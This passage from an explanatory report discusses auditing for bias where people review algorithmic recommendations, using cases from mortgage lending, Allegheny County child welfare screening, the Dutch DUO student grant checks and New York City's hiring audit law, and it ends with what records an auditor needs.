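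However, a double standard could produce the same pattern. Suppose the strength of Black and white applicants follows the same normal distribution, and every lender sets its cutoff 0.2 standard deviations higher for Black applicants. A lenient lender that refuses 2% of white applicants would refuse 3.2% of Black applicants, while a strict lender that refuses 15% of white applicants would refuse 20.2% of Black applicants. The gap is about four times as large at the strict lender because more applicants are close to its cutoff. The comparison therefore makes hidden risk factors plausible but doesn't show how much of the 2 points they explain.

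Lenders also have to give a reason for each refusal. Much of the unexplained gap came from refusals attributed to incomplete applications or information the lender could not verify. These reasons may be accurate, but staff can influence how complete an application is. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of processing delays. If loan officers give some applicants less help, the bias enters the file before the underwriter sees it, and adjusting for the finished file would hide that bias. The analysis also leaves out applications that people withdrew or never completed, although a separate check of credit inquiries found no consistent sign that lenders discouraged minority applicants from applying.

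### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

Workers who screen calls to child maltreatment hotlines often decide whether to investigate without anyone visiting or speaking to the family, and they struggle to make systematic use of old records about everyone connected to a call (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018). In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses such records into a risk score from 1 to 20. The score doesn't include the allegation itself, which only the call worker hears. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to.

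When the tool was introduced, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this accidental experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They worked out the correct scores and compared them with those the workers had seen.

Suppose workers see a score of 10 for two groups of calls, but the correct score is 10 for the first group and 17 for the second. Workers who rely only on the displayed score will investigate both groups equally often. If they investigate the second group more often, they must be using other information that is correlated with the correct score.

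De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, but were less likely to follow it when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. In a later version of the study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) call decisions to reject a wrong score "corrective overrides".

This is good evidence that the workers did not simply defer to the software. It is weaker evidence that they knew something missing from the county's records, since they could have read the same records that the software processed incorrectly. The correct score is also only a prediction, so decisions that match it more closely don't prove that children were safer. Workers who correct many of the software's errors may still treat Black and white families differently.

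In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared four years of decisions by workers who used an algorithmic tool with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. Under the tool alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for reports about Black children than for reports about white children. The gap in the workers' actual decisions was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limitations.

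This comparison uses only the scores and decisions in the log, so it does not need data on outcomes, as an audit of error rates would. The reduction has two possible explanations. Workers may have recognised that some Black families' scores were too high, for example because these families had more contact with public agencies, or they may have required stronger evidence before investigating a report about a Black child. If they required stronger evidence, more Black children in danger would have gone without help. The comparison also does not show what the gap would have been if workers had never seen a score.

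As in Dane County, agreement with a score doesn't prove that the score had any influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme scores but disregarded those in the middle.

### Checks on student grants in the Netherlands

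The Dutch education agency DUO pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. To find students who were claiming it wrongly, DUO used a risk profile with three criteria: type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. Employees then went through the students in order of risk score and chose whom to check, usually with a home visit. The profile did not use ethnicity, but in 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the accused students represented by lawyers had a migration background.

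DUO commissioned the Dutch foundation Algorithm Audit to investigate. The agency had no data on students' origins, so the foundation's first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), could not measure bias against students with a migration background. Statistics Netherlands later supplied totals by origin for each stage of the process, and the foundation's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports the resulting stage-by-stage audit. In the table, a non-European background means that the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

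| Share of students with a non-European background | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22% | 39% |
| Rated high risk by the profile | 36% | 38% |
| Chosen by employees for a check | 63% | 69% |

In 2014, both stages increased the share, but the manual stage increased it more. In 2019, the profile had almost no overall effect, partly because it put many students born outside Europe in an "unknown" category when DUO had no address for their parents. Almost all of the increase that year came from manual selection.

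Employees treated students differently even within the same risk category. Among students the profile rated high risk in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be chosen as those of Dutch origin. Among those rated low risk, they were 1.8 times as likely. The categories are broad, so students with a non-European background may have ranked higher within them, but only a very uneven ranking would produce a ratio of 5.5.

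Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual employees were prejudiced, but its study did not cover how the bias arose at this stage. A likely cause is the written instructions, which directed employees to skip student houses and look for students registered with relatives or close to their parents. The profile had already added points for living close to parents, so distance from parents counted twice. Students registered 0 km from their parents had a risk score 3.7 times the average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit. Students with a non-European background more often lived near their parents, so using distance could widen the gap at both stages even though origin was not a criterion.

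### What DUO's random samples could show

DUO had also checked random samples of 387 students in 2014 and 293 in 2017, without using the profile or manual selection. About 4% of these students were claiming the grant wrongly, compared with 39% of those checked through the normal process in 2014 and 35% in 2019. The normal process used both the profile and employees' choices, so these figures don't show how much each contributed to the higher rate.

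Algorithm Audit used the samples to test the profile's criteria. It found a consistent link between misuse and some distances from the parents' home, but no consistent link with age. Type of education was linked to misuse in 2014 but not in 2017. Type of education mattered for bias because 63% of grant recipients in the lowest levels of vocational education had a non-European background in 2014, compared with 13% at universities. The profile gave vocational students more points on weak evidence that they were a higher risk.

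The samples were too small to compare rates of misuse between students of different origins. If the 2014 sample reflected all recipients, it included about 85 students with a non-European background. At the average rate of misuse, about three of them would have been claiming wrongly. Even if their true rate had been twice that of Dutch students, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant. To detect a difference of 2 percentage points, DUO would have needed a sample of at least 2,000.

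An outcome test on the normal checks would not settle the matter either, because it would rely on inspectors' findings, which were themselves human judgements that Algorithm Audit could not examine for bias. Students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be chosen for a check, but only 3 times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong. So among students chosen for a check, those with a non-European background were about half as likely to be cleared by a visit. This could mean that employees had stronger grounds for choosing them, or that the inspectors' findings were biased. Students won one in four court cases against DUO, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

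To separate the two stages, the audit therefore used the full records of whom the profile flagged and whom employees chose. The random samples could not show whether extra misuse justified the extra checks at either stage. The government stopped using the profile in June 2023, apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, and planned to select students for checks at random instead.

### New York City's hiring law

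New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring software for bias every year and to publish a summary. Fines go up to $1,500 per violation, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024).

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city, which began enforcing its rules in July 2023, interprets this narrowly. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score or recommendation alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A tool needs no audit if a recruiter gives its score the same weight as an interview and a work sample. Since the employer decides how much weight the score gets, it largely decides whether the law applies.

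The main result of an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Both calculations use the tool's output, not the recruiter's final decision.

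The ratio can therefore look acceptable when the final decisions do not. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of men and 45% of women, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.9. A recruiter then interviews 40% of the recommended men, but only 30% of the recommended women, and nobody else. This means that 20% of all men and 13.5% of all women get an interview, a ratio of about 0.68. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the published audit would report 0.9. (Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum.)

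Using the median can also hide a gap in the tool's own scores. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top tenth of scorers and all of them are men.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers that consider their tools exempt don't have to say so. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

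The annual audit was still a legal requirement in August 2026, when *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) made a different criticism of it, that a failing ratio doesn't show an employer which decisions to review. Barach's software rescores each candidate after replacing details that reveal group membership, and flags those whose result changes. In tests on two public datasets, reviewing the 5% of decisions it ranked highest would have found 55% of the people the scoring model had harmed. However, Barach counted people as harmed if their result changed in this same kind of rescoring, so the test partly assumes the method is right.

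The method also works only on the software. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to submit their own test cases to a system, because they can then attribute what they find to that system. An audit of a recruiter's past decisions has to rely on what the employer recorded at the time.

### What to record

An auditor needs five items besides the applicant's file and group membership. An organisation that doesn't want its staff to see group membership can store it separately, or have a statistics agency link it later, as in the Dutch case.

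| Item | What it allows an auditor to identify |
|---|---|
| The recommendation as shown | The gap in the advice, and the gap in overrides among people who got the same advice |
| The final decision | The gap that people actually experienced |
| The reviewer's identity | Differences between reviewers, if they receive comparable cases |
| The reason for an override | How much of the gap in overrides comes from each stated reason |
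| Outcomes for a small random sample | Each group's average risk, including people whom the process would normally pass over |

The organisation must record the recommendation that the reviewer saw. If Allegheny County had kept only corrected scores, the workers' responses to wrong scores would have looked like ordinary disagreements with the tool. The organisation should also record the software version and when the reviewer opened the recommendation, since advice read after the decision cannot have influenced it.

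An organisation can identify reviewers by a code alone. An auditor can then tell whether a gap comes from a few reviewers or from nearly all of them, which would have helped to distinguish individual bias from the effect of written instructions at DUO. If the organisation also assigns cases by rota, the auditor can use the methods developed for New York's bail judges.

If an organisation records reasons only for overrides, an auditor can't tell from those reasons alone whether reviewers treat groups equally. Suppose a lender's officers refuse 40 recommended applicants in group A and 80 in group B because of a missing document. The officers may be applying the rule equally, or they may be ignoring missing documents in group A. To find out, the auditor has to know how many approved applicants in each group also lacked the document. Reviewers should therefore record such facts for every case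 before making the decision. Even then, the log contains only the reason the reviewer gave, which may not be the real one.

The random sample should be large enough to compare groups, and the organisation should draw part of it after the algorithm flags cases but before employees choose among them. DUO, for example, could have visited 500 students picked at random from the profile's high-risk list before employees chose from it. If 10% of them had been claiming wrongly, compared with 4% of all students and 39% of those chosen by employees, the auditor could have seen how much the profile and the employees each added. With enough students from each group, the auditor could also have checked whether the employees' extra checks on one group found extra misuse.

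Random checks are easy to justify when they require only a home visit. But to run them, a lender would have to approve some applicants it expects to default, and a child welfare agency can't ignore a serious report for the sake of an audit. Both can instead sample only less serious cases. A second reviewer can also reread a random selection of cases, although this measures only consistency.

To measure how the advice changes decisions, the organisation also has to withhold it in some randomly chosen cases, as Dane County did.
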